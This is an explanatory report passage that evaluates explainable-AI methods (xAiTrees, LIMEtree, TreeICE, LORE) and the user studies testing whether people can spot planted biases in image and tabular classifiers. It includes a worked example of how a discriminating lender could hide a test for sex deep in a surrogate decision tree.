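No method led a majority of volunteers to name any of the three cues. Tree-CaOC had the highest results in both detection and identification only for the cushion, although Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues write that it did for all three biases. For the grid, ACE had slightly more detections. For the human, IG-Tree-CaOC equalled Tree-CaOC on detection and beat it on identification, by 13 people to 12.

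These exceptions are too small to mean much, but so are some of Tree-CaOC's leads. Its identification rate for the grid was 46.9%, compared with ACE's 44.1%, but 15 people identified the grid with each method, out of 32 answers for Tree-CaOC and 34 for ACE. Tree-CaOC's advantage over LIME came mostly from the grid, which 15 people named with Tree-CaOC and 2 with LIME. The difference was smaller for the cushion, which 6 and 2 people named, and there was none for the human, which 12 people named with each method.

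Volunteers noticed something other than the animal more often than they named it. With Tree-CaOC, 15 people gave an answer that counted as detecting the cushion, but 9 of them answered only "background". Of the 19 who detected the grid, 15 also named it. A few bars are probably enough to recognise a grid, while part of a cushion can look like any other piece of cloth.

The researchers attribute the best results to methods that consider a network's wider behaviour, namely Ms-IV, ACE, Tree-CaOC and IG-Tree-CaOC. The averages give this limited support, because Tree-Occ, which analyses one picture at a time, did slightly better than Ms-IV and ACE, and LIME was only one percentage point behind those two.

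### One ingredient at a time

Several of the methods differ mainly in one component, so comparing them in pairs suggests what each component added. The table shows how identification changed in each pair.

| Change | Cushion | Grid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge tree instead of a sliding square, with plain occlusion | 5.9 → 2.9 | 0 → 39.4 | 32.4 → 12.1 |
| Edge tree instead of Ms-IV's squares, with CaOC | 14.7 → 18.8 | 17.6 → 46.9 | 17.6 → 36.4 |
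| CaOC instead of plain occlusion, on the edge tree | 2.9 → 18.8 | 39.4 → 46.9 | 12.1 → 36.4 |
| CaOC instead of plain occlusion, on the Integrated Gradients tree | 0 → 0 | 31.3 → 26.5 | 18.2 → 39.4 |
| Integrated Gradients instead of edges, with plain occlusion | 2.9 → 0 | 39.4 → 31.3 | 12.1 → 18.2 |
| Integrated Gradients instead of edges, with CaOC | 18.8 → 0 | 46.9 → 26.5 | 36.4 → 39.4 |

The region tree made the largest difference on the grid. Nobody named the grid with plain occlusion, but 13 people did when the researchers replaced the sliding square with regions from an edge tree. The square was probably too small. It was 14 pixels wide, in pictures about 224 pixels wide, so it could cover only a small piece of the grid at a time and left the rest for the network to use. A region tree also contains large regions, and covering one of those can remove most of the grid at once. Since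 the second network also relied most clearly on its cue, this is the study's best evidence that a region tree can help people find a bias.

When the planted bias was a human, the same change reduced the number of volunteers who identified it from 11 to 4. Detection hardly changed (41.2% and 42.4%), so volunteers still saw that the highlighted regions lay outside the animal, but fewer could tell that those regions showed a person.

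CaOC improved identification of all three cues on the edge tree, though only two more people identified the grid. On the tree built from Integrated Gradients, it helped only with the human cue. The benefit of CaOC therefore seems to depend on whether people can recognise the regions, which is plausible because a better choice of region doesn't help a viewer who can't tell what it shows.

Building the tree from Integrated Gradients lowered identification in four of the six comparisons and raised it slightly in the other two. For the cushion, though, people could still read the heatmaps. With IG-Tree-CaOC, 88% answered "Animal", and they may have been right if the first network mostly used the cat. The third network also recognised most ordinary cats, so "Animal" should have been a common answer there too, but only 3% gave it with IG-Tree-CaOC and 3% with LIME. Either that network used the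 background of these five pictures more than its accuracy suggests, or both methods misled the volunteers.

### Small numbers of people and pictures

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that they had few volunteers, and they report no significance tests. With Tree-CaOC, 18.8% of volunteers named the cushion, which fits 6 people out of 32. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate among similar people is about 9% to 35%. With Ms-IV, the next best method on the cushion, 14.7% named it, which fits 5 people out of 34 and gives an interval of about 6% to 30%. One more correct answer for Ms-IV would have nearly closed the gap.

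Larger gaps are harder to judge because the same people answered for both methods. With the human as the cue, 12 of 33 people named it with Tree-CaOC and 4 of 33 with Tree-Occ. If the same 33 people answered both questions, the significance of this gap depends on how the two groups overlap. If all four who succeeded with Tree-Occ also succeeded with Tree-CaOC, eight people did better with Tree-CaOC and nobody did worse, and chance alone would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time. If all four instead failed with Tree-CaOC, 12 people did better with Tree-CaOC and 4 with Tree-Occ, which chance would produce about 8% of the time. The published percentages are compatible with both cases.

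Everyone also saw the same five pictures for each network, a weakness that more volunteers would not fix. Results varied widely between cues. With ACE, 44% of people named the grid but nobody named the cushion. Excluding the grid lowers Tree-CaOC's average identification from 34% to 28%, raises LIME's from 16% to 21%, and lowers Tree-Occ's from 18% to 7.5%, well below LIME's. Three cues and 15 pictures are too few to say how these methods would rank on a fourth network.

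The researchers also had to choose a cut-off for each xAiTrees heatmap, which determines how much of the picture stays visible. They write that this choice "depends on experimentation" but do not explain how they made it for the volunteers' pictures. As in the dishwasher example, a stricter cut-off can change which object stays visible. Someone who knows that the cue is a cushion could, even unintentionally, choose a cut-off that shows it well.

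### Were the non-experts any good at it?

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues publish only totals for the whole group, so the results do not show whether Tree-CaOC's advantage was as large for the non-experts as for the rest. Over half of the 34 volunteers were non-experts, so at most 16 had more expertise. No more than 15 people named any one cue with any one method, so all of those correct answers could have come from the more expert volunteers, although that is unlikely.

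The researchers also do not define "non-expert", so the group may include people with some training in machine learning. They could have reported results by level of expertise without recruiting more people, but the margins of error would have been even wider, since the larger group had about 18 people.

### What people might have named without a heatmap

The study had no input-output baseline, in which volunteers would have judged only the original pictures and their labels. Volunteers always saw the five original pictures above the heatmaps, and their task was to find parts that the pictures had in common. If all five showed a cat on a cushion, volunteers could notice the cushions without using the heatmaps. The Two4Two experiment compared concepts and counterfactuals with plain examples, which shows that a baseline is feasible.

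Nobody named the cushion or the grid with Grad-CAM, so seeing the originals clearly did not make the answer obvious. But these low scores do not show how volunteers would have done without a heatmap. With Grad-CAM, 97% of them thought the highlights for the cushion network showed the animal, and all of them thought so for the grid network. A highlighted cat gives people a good reason to answer "cat", so they might have mentioned the cushion more often with no heatmap.

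Volunteers also saw the same pictures repeatedly. The percentages fit totals of 32 to 34 answers for each question, so almost everyone must have judged all ten methods. For each method, the form showed the three networks in turn, so a typical volunteer saw the same five cats on cushions ten times. Someone who recognised the grid with one method could remember it for the next. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues do not report the order of the methods or whether it varied between people. Their results and figures list the four versions of xAiTrees last. If the form did too, memory could have helped those versions most.

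But memory cannot have strongly affected every answer. Six people named the cushion with Tree-CaOC, but nobody named it with IG-Tree-Occ or IG-Tree-CaOC, which come later in the published order. If the form used the same order, those six changed their answers when the highlights changed. A study could avoid the problem by showing each person only one method, but with 34 people and ten methods, each method would have only three or four volunteers.

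### Readable heatmaps and faithful ones

Volunteers did best with Tree-CaOC, which had done poorly in the researchers' tests of fidelity. On an ordinary ResNet18, the type of network they also used for the planted biases, covering the regions Tree-CaOC highlighted did not weaken the prediction in 37% of pictures, compared with 5% for Tree-Occ. In those pictures, the highlighted regions together either had no effect on the network's prediction or counted against it.

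A heatmap could score well in the study by drawing attention to the cue, whether or not the network used it. A program that always highlighted everything except the animal would have scored very well on detection. For the cushion, Tree-CaOC drew the fewest "Animal" answers, 28% compared with 32% to 97% for the other nine methods. It may have revealed a reliance on cushions that the others missed, or it may have highlighted cushions that had little influence on a network that could recognise most cats without them. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues report no fidelity tests on the three biased networks. Such tests could have helped to decide between these explanations.

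Another test would have been to show volunteers the same pictures with heatmaps from a network without the planted bias. If they had named the cushion just as often, their answers would have reflected the explanation method rather than the network. The same group had people compare networks in an earlier experiment. Rodrigues reports in *Publications* that people who saw Ms-IV's images of a network's concepts could detect the existence of bias among a given set of networks.

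The 2024 form included heatmaps from unbiased networks only in its second part, which asked for preferences. For each of four pictures, volunteers chose the heatmap that best showed "representative parts of the animal". For two of the pictures, over 70% chose Tree-Occ or Tree-CaOC. Integrated Gradients came first for the third with 26.5%, and Grad-CAM came first for the fourth with 60.6%, compared with 18.2% for Tree-CaOC. The researchers concluded that people like to see the whole animal highlighted. That preference could hinder someone looking for a bias, since Grad-CAM, the favourite for the fourth picture, had the lowest average identification of all ten methods.

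## LIMEtree, which replaces a list of weights with a decision tree

A heatmap from xAiTrees gives each region of a picture one level of importance, so it cannot show that a region matters only when another is visible. A decision tree can show this, because the answer to one test determines the next. LIMEtree fits such a tree to a model's behaviour around a single input. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach proposed the method in 2020 in *LIMEtree*, and their final version appeared in 2025 with a pilot study of eight people. None of the eight had to look for a bias, and six had a background in machine learning, so two larger studies of other decision trees provide better evidence of how non-experts cope with them.

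### One tree for several classes

Like LIME, LIMEtree first switches regions of a picture (or words of a text) on and off and records the model's outputs. LIME then fits a separate weighted sum for each class, which makes the classes hard to compare. If the sum for "wolf" is 0.4, the reader can't tell whether "husky" has the other 0.6 or three breeds have 0.2 each. LIMEtree instead fits a single multi-output regression tree, so all the classes share the same tests. Each leaf (the end point of a branch) holds an estimated probability for every class the analyst wants to explain.

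Sokol and Flach measure the tree's error with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{\sum_{z}\omega(z)}\sum_{z}\omega(z)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c\in C}\bigl(f_c(z)-g_c(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here *z* is one pattern of visible and hidden regions, *f*_c(*z*) is the model's probability for class *c* on the copy with that pattern, and *g*_c(*z*) is the tree's estimate of that probability. As in LIME, the weight ω(*z*) is larger for copies with less hidden. The number *k* is 1 if the analyst explains one class and 2 if the set *C* contains more than one. With several classes, the squared errors for one copy can add up to as much as 2 when the model and the tree are each certain of a different class, so dividing by 2 keeps the loss between 0 and 1.

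They also measure complexity, as a share of the largest tree that *d* regions allow:

$$\Omega=\frac{\text{depth}}{d}\quad\text{or}\quad\Omega=\frac{\text{number of leaves}}{2^{d}}$$

Depth is the number of tests on the longest path. Formally, the best tree has the smallest sum of loss and complexity. In practice, the software adds tests until the loss falls to a level the analyst has set.

### What a weighted sum misses

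Suppose that a network labels a photograph "wolf", and an analyst divides the picture into an animal, some snow and some rocks. Hiding every possible selection of regions gives eight copies. The rocks make no difference, so four rows cover all eight (the numbers are invented):

| Animal | Snow | Network: wolf | Network: husky | Weighted sum: wolf | Weighted sum: husky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
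| Visible | Hidden | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

If all copies count equally, LIME's weights for "wolf" are +0.5 for the animal, +0.4 for the snow and 0 for the rocks. For "husky" they are +0.5, −0.4 and 0. The weighted sums are off by 0.2 in every row, and both sets of weights give negative probabilities in some rows.

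Snow adds 0.8 to the network's output for "wolf" when the animal is visible and nothing when the animal is hidden. Its weight is 0.4, the average of the two, which doesn't show that the effect of snow depends on the animal. A network without this interaction could get exactly the same weights, as with the SHAP scores for the two loan models.

LIMEtree would fit this tree to the first network:

- Is the animal visible? If not, wolf 0 and husky 0.
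- If it is, is the snow visible? If so, wolf 0.9 and husky 0.1. If not, wolf 0.1 and husky 0.9.

Before any test, the tree predicts the average of all the copies, and its loss is 0.1425. It tests for the animal first because that lowers the loss to 0.08, while starting with the snow would lower it only to 0.1025. The second test, for the snow, lowers the loss to 0, compared with 0.04 for the weighted sums. The tree uses two of three possible levels and three of eight possible leaves. It shows that when there is an animal, which animal the network reports depends on the snow.

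### Six kinds of explanation from one tree

The drawing of the tree is only one way to present it. Sokol and Flach list five others, and the wolf tree can provide them all:

| Type | What the reader would get |
|---|---|
| Importance scores | Snow 56%, animal 44%, rocks 0% |
| Rule | If the animal and the snow are both visible, then wolf 0.9 |
| What-if answer | With the snow hidden, husky 0.9 |
| Counterfactual | To get "husky", hide the snow |
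| Similar cases | The copy with only the rocks hidden reaches the same leaf |

Each region's importance score is its share of the total fall in the loss. The scores are never negative and cover all the classes together, so unlike LIME's weights, they do not show that snow counts towards "wolf" and against "husky". The counterfactual gives the most direct clue to the bias. A person can also put conditions on it, for example by asking how to get "husky" with the snow still in view. In this tree, no branch leads to "husky" under that condition.

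The answers all come from one tree, so they cannot contradict one another as separately computed explanations might. But they can all be wrong if the tree imitates the model badly.

*LIMEtree* uses the example of a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, divided into eight numbered regions. The network, Inception v3, gave "tennis ball" a probability of 99.28% and "golden retriever" 0.67%. Region 8 is the ball, and regions 2 and 7 lie next to it. Region 3 contains the dog's face, and region 1 is another part of the dog.

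| Hidden regions | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| 8 | Golden retriever, 97% |
| 8 and 1 | Tennis ball, 94% |
| 8, 1, 2 and 7 | Labrador retriever, 98% |
| 2, 3 and 7 | Golden retriever, 54% |
| All except 8 and 7 | Tennis ball, 97% |
| All except 8 and 1 | Tennis ball, 51% |

The second row is the most surprising. With the ball hidden, the network predicted "golden retriever", but hiding part of the dog as well changed the prediction back to "tennis ball". Sokol and Flach note that the regions beside the ball probably contain some of its pixels, such as its white stripe. The third row fits this, since the network predicted a dog when those regions were hidden too. So when part of the ball was still visible, region 1 seems to have determined whether the network predicted the dog or the ball. LIME's single weight for that region can't represent this.

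LIMEtree found these cases because someone asked for them. The second row came from asking whether the network could still predict "tennis ball" without the ball, and the fourth from asking how to get "golden retriever" with the ball in place. A person who didn't suspect anything odd might ask only about the ball.

A person also helped define the regions by merging small patches drawn by software into larger ones. Merging makes a tree shorter and easier to read, but it can hide a bias. If the person merged a photographer's watermark with the grass around it, no test in the tree could separate the two.

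### When the tree matches the model exactly

Sokol and Flach prove two fidelity guarantees. Both require that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and that each pattern of visible and hidden parts corresponds to exactly one input. Pictures meet the second condition if the software always covers a region in the same way, and texts meet it if the software keeps track of the words and their order. Tables generally do not, because LIME usually sorts numbers into ranges, and a range such as "income between 20,000 and 30,000" could stand for thousands of different incomes.

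The weaker guarantee covers one copy for each leaf. The software finds the copy that reaches the leaf with the fewest regions hidden, runs the model on it, and writes the model's output into the leaf. Rules and counterfactuals based on those copies are then exact, but the tree can become less accurate for other copies. Suppose the wolf network gave "wolf" 0.2 when only the snow was visible and 0 when everything was hidden. The leaf for "animal hidden" would originally contain the average, 0.1. The correction changes it to 0.2, which is right when only the animal is hidden but 0.2 too high when the snow is hidden too.

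The stronger guarantee covers every copy and needs a complete tree, with one leaf for each of the 2^*d* patterns. Three regions need 8 leaves, eight need 256, and twenty need over a million. Such a tree is exact because it stores the model's output for every pattern, like a lookup table. Even 256 leaves are too many for a person to read, so software has to pick out a counterfactual or a what-if answer for the user.

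Sokol and Flach tested LIMEtree on three image datasets and two tabular datasets. The losses below are from the 2024 version and cover the model's three most probable classes; lower is better. The trees in the third column had two-thirds of the maximum depth. The trees with corrected leaves had three-quarters of the maximum depth for images and the full maximum depth for tabular data.

| Data | LIME | Tree | Tree with corrected leaves | Complete tree |
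|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures) | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures) | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Wine (table) | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.580 | 0.008 |
| Forest cover (table) | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.351 | 0.007 |

The corrected trees failed badly on tabular data, as expected from the condition about ranges. An analyst explaining a loan model should therefore not apply the correction.

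Sokol and Flach say the ordinary trees beat LIME at two-thirds of its complexity, but they compare the depth of a tree with the length of a list. For a picture with 12 regions, LIME has 12 weights per class, while a tree of two-thirds depth has eight levels and up to 256 leaves. An earlier version has a fairer comparison for readers, in which trees with 20% to 30% of the maximum depth did about as well as LIME on ImageNet. For 12 regions, such a tree has about three levels and at most eight leaves, which a person could read.

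Even a complete tree is exact only for one way of hiding regions. In the 2020 text, Inception v3 labelled a photograph "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When Sokol and Flach hid all but one region by filling the others with their average colours, the top label was still "Eskimo dog", at 77%. When they filled them with black, it was "Siberian husky", at 59%. Two complete trees for the same network and photograph could therefore disagree even though both have zero loss.

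### The pilot study with eight people

The eight participants in the 2025 study were six men and two women aged 18 to 45. Six had a background in machine learning and three knew something about explainable AI. None were paid.

Each participant saw a picture divided into three regions, containing for instance a cat, a dog and a ball. The methods explained six labels, the network's two most relevant for each object, such as "tabby" and "tiger cat" for the cat. LIME used six charts, and LIMEtree used one tree with three levels. Participants used both methods, in random order and without learning their names, after a short tutorial on reading trees. Before seeing either method's explanations, they answered similar questions from intuition.

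Participants answered questions about how the presence of one object affected the network's confidence that another was there. They could say that the confidence rose, fell or did not change. Each method had six questions, one for each ordered pair of the three objects.

Participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. Sokol and Flach don't publish raw scores or say whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. Eight people answering six questions give 48 answers per method. If 24 were right with LIME, a relative gain of 25% would mean 30 right with the tree, while a gain of 25 percentage points would mean 36. Sokol and Flach report no significance test, and with so few participants, the gain could depend heavily on one or two of them under either reading.

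All eight participants rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the tree difficult or very difficult. Sokol and Flach conclude that people misread LIME's charts and were overconfident. The ratings support part of this, since people found LIME easier but did worse with it. But a chart can be easy to read without making the reader confident, and the study reports no separate measure of confidence. The charts may also have misled people who read them correctly, because LIME's weights only approximate the network. A tree with three levels can represent every combination of three regions, so it could contain the network's exact outputs.

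The intuition questions checked whether people used the explanations at all. Sokol and Flach report a "negligible overlap" between the intuitive answers and the later ones. It is unclear how they measured this, since with three answers to choose from, even random responses would agree about a third of the time. They also do not report how many intuitive answers were correct, which would have given a rough idea of how much either method helped.

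The task came close to finding a bias, because if a cat raises the network's confidence in "dog", the network is using something outside the dog. But the question named the cat, so participants only had to say whether it raised or lowered the network's confidence, whereas someone identifying a bias would have had to think of the cat themselves. The tree's advantage may not extend to non-experts, because only two of the eight participants had no background in machine learning, and the group as a whole struggled with the tree. Sokol and Flach plan to have software extract the answers, but they have not tested that with people.

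### Rules against weights

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared trees with weights in a much larger experiment, with 340 people recruited online. Participants saw explanations of two small neural networks, one that graded wine from its chemistry and one that sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Each network used six attributes. The explanations were global surrogates, so the same tree or list of weights applied to every wine. Both kinds of explanation agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown, so a difference in fidelity on those cases can't explain any difference in people's results.

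One group saw decision trees with two or three levels, and another saw three or six weights. A third group saw a tree on some trials and weights on others, but never both together, so this condition does not test a combined display.

Participants first predicted the network's answer in 40 cases and learned the right answer after each. They saw the explanation in only some of these cases. In another 40 cases, they changed one attribute to try to reverse the network's answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on the first task.

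People predicted 78.7% of the mushroom cases and 74.8% of the wine cases correctly when they could see the tree, but both figures fell to 63.9% when it was hidden. For people given weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. On wine, they scored 72.3% from memory, higher than people who had learned a tree. On mushrooms, with the explanation visible, they scored 65.6%, lower than people who could see a tree.

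Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees worked better on the mushroom data because it contained more non-linear relationships and the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves. The first reason agrees with the wolf example, in which a tree helped because two regions acted together. When attributes contribute more or less independently, a list of weights leaves out less information.

In an earlier round, 24 students thought aloud while they worked, and their comments suggest why trees are harder to remember. When they could see the tree, they followed its branches to an answer. From memory, they had to recall an attribute, its threshold and the next attribute, and one student used a threshold of 0.56 instead of 0.72. With weights, some students ignored the numbers and remembered only which attributes counted for or against an answer. That is enough to make a fair guess, but someone who forgets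 the second test in a tree cannot continue.

The second task was harder for everyone. On the wine data, people shown weights reversed the network's answer in 43.6% of cases, compared with 26.8% for people shown trees. On the mushroom data, the difference was not significant. People shown trees tended to make smaller changes, probably because they saw a threshold in the tree and moved the value just past it. The network's own boundary may lie elsewhere, so a change that reverses the tree's answer may not reverse the network's. Similarly, if a tree only approximates a bank's loan model, an applicant could reach the income threshold in the tree and still be refused a loan.

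Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built CoXAM, a computer simulation of how people read, remember and apply the two formats. Its accuracy on the prediction task had a correlation of 0.91 with people's. According to the simulation, people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of their attempts to reverse an answer, which is quick but often fails. The 43% is inferred from a fitted model, because the 340 participants did not report how they made each choice.

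Every participant in the study saw explanations at some point. In the trials without one, people could still use what they had learned earlier from the tree or the weights, so these trials tested memory and don't show how people would do if they saw only the network's inputs and outputs. Participants also learned the network's answer after every prediction, which may explain some of their success. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a check on whether they understood the displays. The results therefore describe only the roughly 53% who passed, and ordinary users may do worse with both formats.

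### Trees among eight kinds of help

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did include a group without explanations. They assigned 286 people to eight conditions, about 36 in each. Everyone read short passages and answered multiple-choice questions, with a suggested answer from a virtual assistant. One group also saw a flow chart with three true-or-false checks. The other six groups that received explanations each saw one of the following: a counterfactual, a sentence about the most relevant feature, scores for all the features, similar past cases, probabilities, or the percentages of experts who chose each answer.

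People rated counterfactuals, sentences about a feature and similar cases as significantly more explainable than probabilities. No significant difference is listed for decision trees. People who rated the assistant as more explainable also tended to trust it more and answer more questions correctly, but this correlation could run in either direction. Explanations did not change how often people followed the assistant's advice.

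Silva and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand to ensure they were relevant and of good quality, so the experiment compared the formats at their best, without the errors of a real surrogate. It also measured how well people answered questions with the assistant's help, and a person can answer correctly without knowing what the assistant relied on.

### How a tree can bury a bias

A tree can also summarise many separate explanations. In 2018, Aggarwal and colleagues merged LIME explanations of many applicants from a German credit dataset into one tree and used it to search for discrimination. A computer can search every branch of such a tree, however long, but a person is more likely to start at the top and stop after a few levels, assuming that the most important tests come first.

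That assumption can be wrong. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) describes how the operator of a discriminating system can push the question about group membership deep into a surrogate tree, where readers may miss it. This can work even if the tree contains no errors, as the example of an invented lender shows.

The lender receives 1,000 applications, half of them from women. It requires applicants to have a high income and own a home. Among both men and women, 40% meet each condition, and the two conditions are independent, so 80 men and 80 women meet both. The lender accepts the 80 men and refuses every woman.

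A program that fits a decision tree to these outcomes looks for the test that best separates accepted applicants from refused ones. Testing for income sets aside 600 people, all of them refused, while testing for sex sets aside only 500, so income comes first (home ownership would do equally well). Among the 400 people with high incomes, testing for home ownership sets aside 240 and testing for sex 200, so home ownership comes second. Sex appears only on the third level, even though the lender refuses every woman.

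The same result follows from Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is. It equals the chance that two applicants drawn at random, with replacement, had different outcomes. Suppose that a test applies to a group in which the lender accepted a share *r*, that a share *p* of the group passes the test, and that the lender refused everyone who fails it. The test then lowers the impurity by

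$$2r^2\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

The reduction is greater when *p* is smaller, so a condition that 40% meet always comes before one that 50% meet. At the top of the tree, where *r* is 0.08, the reduction is 0.0192 for income and 0.0128 for sex. The lender can push sex down another level by adding another condition that fewer than half of the applicants meet. With four such conditions, each met by 40%, sex would be on the fifth level, which only about 26 of the 1,000 applicants would reach. An analyst who limits the tree's depth, or the size of its smallest group, might never see the test for sex.

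If the analyst stops the original tree after two tests, it still agrees with the lender on 92% of applicants, but a tree that refused everyone would agree just as often. The only visible clue that the shortened tree is missing something is its last group, 160 homeowners with high incomes, of whom the lender accepted half. The tree doesn't show what separated the two halves.

A list of weights would make it easier to see that this lender considers sex. A weighted sum fitted to the same 1,000 decisions gives +0.20 for a high income, +0.20 for a home and +0.16 for being a man. Adding more conditions of the same kind would shrink all the weights, but the weight for sex would stay four-fifths as large as each of the others. The tree is better, though, at showing that an applicant must meet all the conditions at once.

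Counterfactuals from the complete tree would also reveal the bias, because every refused woman would have to be a man to be accepted, whatever else she had to change. Software that suggests only changes an applicant can make would leave out the change of sex. Someone without any explanation could still find the bias by counting the decisions, because the lender accepted 80 of 500 men and none of 500 women.

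## TreeICE and UnCLE, which build trees and rules out of concepts

LIMEtree's trees test numbered regions of an image, so the reader has to look at the picture to learn that region 8 is a tennis ball. TreeICE and UnCLE instead test for concepts, such as "yellow body" or "dull plot". TreeICE takes its concepts from inside an image network, while UnCLE gets them from a large pretrained model. In studies of both methods, people predicted a model's answers better with trees or rules than with scores for concepts. Neither study tested whether anyone could find a bias.

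### Concepts from a network's activations

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, built TreeICE on ICE, an earlier method that Miller had helped to develop. Both methods start from the activations in a convolutional network's last scanning layer. At each position in a picture, this layer produces a long list of numbers, none of them negative. ICE looks for a few patterns that add up to these lists. It stacks the lists in a table *A*, with one row per position, and approximates *A* by multiplying two smaller tables:

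$$A \approx SD,\qquad \text{minimising } \lVert A-SD\rVert \text{ with } S\ge 0,\ D\ge 0$$

Each row of *D* is a pattern of activations that serves as a concept, and *S* records how strongly each concept appears at each position. Suppose the activations at one position are (2, 4, 1), and the patterns are (1, 2, 0) for "yellow body" and (0, 0, 1) for "twig". Twice the first pattern plus the second equals (2, 4, 1), so the scores are 2 and 1. Since no number can be negative, one concept can't cancel another, and the patterns tend to match separate parts of a picture.

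TreeICE averages each concept's scores over all positions in a picture to get one number per concept. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's answers from these numbers, so the tree is a global surrogate for the network. Each test compares one concept's score with a threshold, and the branches are labelled "Similar" and "Not similar". For each concept, the software shows the five pictures with the highest scores and highlights where the concept appears, but it doesn't name the concept. In one example, the first test is for "Concept 9", which Mutahar and Miller describe as a yellow body, and a photograph that passes it ends up classified as a Canada warbler.

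The averaging can make a test misleading. Suppose the network divides a picture into 49 positions, and "yellow body" scores 2 wherever there is yellow plumage and 0 elsewhere. A yellow bird that fills 20 positions gets an average of 0.82, while the same bird further away, filling 5, gets 0.20. If the threshold is 0.5, the tree labels the distant bird "Not similar", although it is visibly yellow.

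### How often the tree agrees with the network

Mutahar and Miller tested TreeICE on a ResNet50 network that identified birds, using groups of 4 to 14 species and 5 to 30 concepts. On new photographs, the tree chose the same species as the network 78.7% of the time on average. ICE, which uses a weighted sum of the concepts instead of a tree, averaged 88.9%.

ICE had an advantage here because ResNet50's last step is a weighted sum of averaged activations and ICE reuses the network's weights, so its only errors come from information lost in the factorisation. With five concepts, so much was lost that ICE's agreement with the network fell to 20% or less in the worst cases. The tree's agreement stayed above 50%, probably because the tree was trained on the network's predictions and could learn to use whatever information the five concepts retained. Neither method improved much beyond 15 concepts.

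On average, then, someone who followed the tree perfectly would reach a different species from the network for about one photograph in five.

### Seventy people predicting birds

Mutahar and Miller ran their experiment with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They removed incomplete and very quick responses, which left 70 of 102. Half of the remaining participants saw trees, and the other half saw ICE's lists of concepts with weights. After three practice examples, each person saw six photographs, each with an explanation covering four species, and predicted which species the network would choose. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

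| | Tree (35 people) | Weighted concepts (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 74.7% | 62.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The difference in correct predictions was less than one photograph out of six. It was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.02), and a two-tailed test would give about 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. People also rated the trees higher for satisfaction and sufficient detail. Their ratings of understanding, completeness and trust did not differ significantly, nor did the time they took.

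The network classified about 98% of the photographs correctly, so predicting its answer was almost the same task as identifying the bird. A participant could do well by matching the photograph to the example pictures, without learning what the network relied on. The experiment also had no input-output baseline. Mutahar and Miller asked participants only for their age and gender, so we don't know how many were non-experts.

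TreeICE could in principle reveal a bias that nobody had suspected, because it factorises the activations for the whole picture, including the background. If a network used the sea to recognise gulls, one of the tree's tests might show five photographs with the water highlighted. The reader would still have to notice that the highlighted areas were outside the birds and recognise them as water. Mutahar and Miller did not plant such a cue.

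### LORE: a rule and the nearest ways out of it

UnCLE can produce several kinds of explanation. The one that combines a tree, concepts and counterfactuals comes from LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues designed for tabular data in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). LORE explains one decision at a time, such as a bank's refusal of a loan.

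LORE first invents about 1,000 similar applicants. It starts with copies of the real one, *x*, then repeatedly swaps values between copies, changes some values at random, and keeps the copies with the highest fitness. For a copy *z* and a model *b*, the fitness is

$$\mathbf{1}[b(z)=b(x)]+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-\mathbf{1}[z=x]$$

Here **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the distance between the two applicants, from 0 to 1. The formula gives higher values to applicants who resemble the real one without being identical and who get the same decision. A second run gives higher values to those who get the opposite decision. Half of the invented applicants therefore fall on each side of the boundary where the decision changes, and many lie close to it.

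LORE then fits a decision tree to these applicants and the model's decisions. The real applicant's path through the tree becomes the rule. To find counterfactuals, LORE counts the conditions that the applicant fails on each path to the opposite decision and keeps the paths with the fewest.

Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is that clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less don't get a loan. Four paths in the tree lead to a loan:

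| Path to a loan | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| Aged 25 or under, clerk, income over 900 | Income |
| Aged over 17 and up to 25, other job | Job |
| Aged over 25, other job, income up to 1,500 | Age and job |
| Aged over 25, income over 1,500 | Age and income |

LORE reports the first two. It counts conditions without weighting them by how hard they are to meet, so a small rise in income and a new occupation each count as one change.

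Such rules can make a bias explicit. In another of the paper's examples, which uses records of criminal defendants, the rule assigns a high risk to repeat offenders aged 39 or under who are African-American. One counterfactual changes the age, and the other changes the race to Native American. A person without training in machine learning could see from this explanation that the model uses race. This works because the table has a column for race. If the model relied on postcodes that correlate with race, the rule would contain only postcodes.

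The tree can also disagree with the model on the case it is supposed to explain. On the defendants' records, LORE's tree agreed with the model on that case 94% of the time. A single tree for the whole dataset agreed 90% of the time and had 12 levels, while LORE's had about five.

The developers of LIME proposed a simpler kind of rule called an anchor. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) defines an anchor as a rule that fixes a prediction, so that changing anything outside the rule doesn't affect it. In practice, the analyst sets how often this has to hold. Anchors doesn't provide counterfactuals, as LORE does.

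### Counterfactuals made of medical concepts

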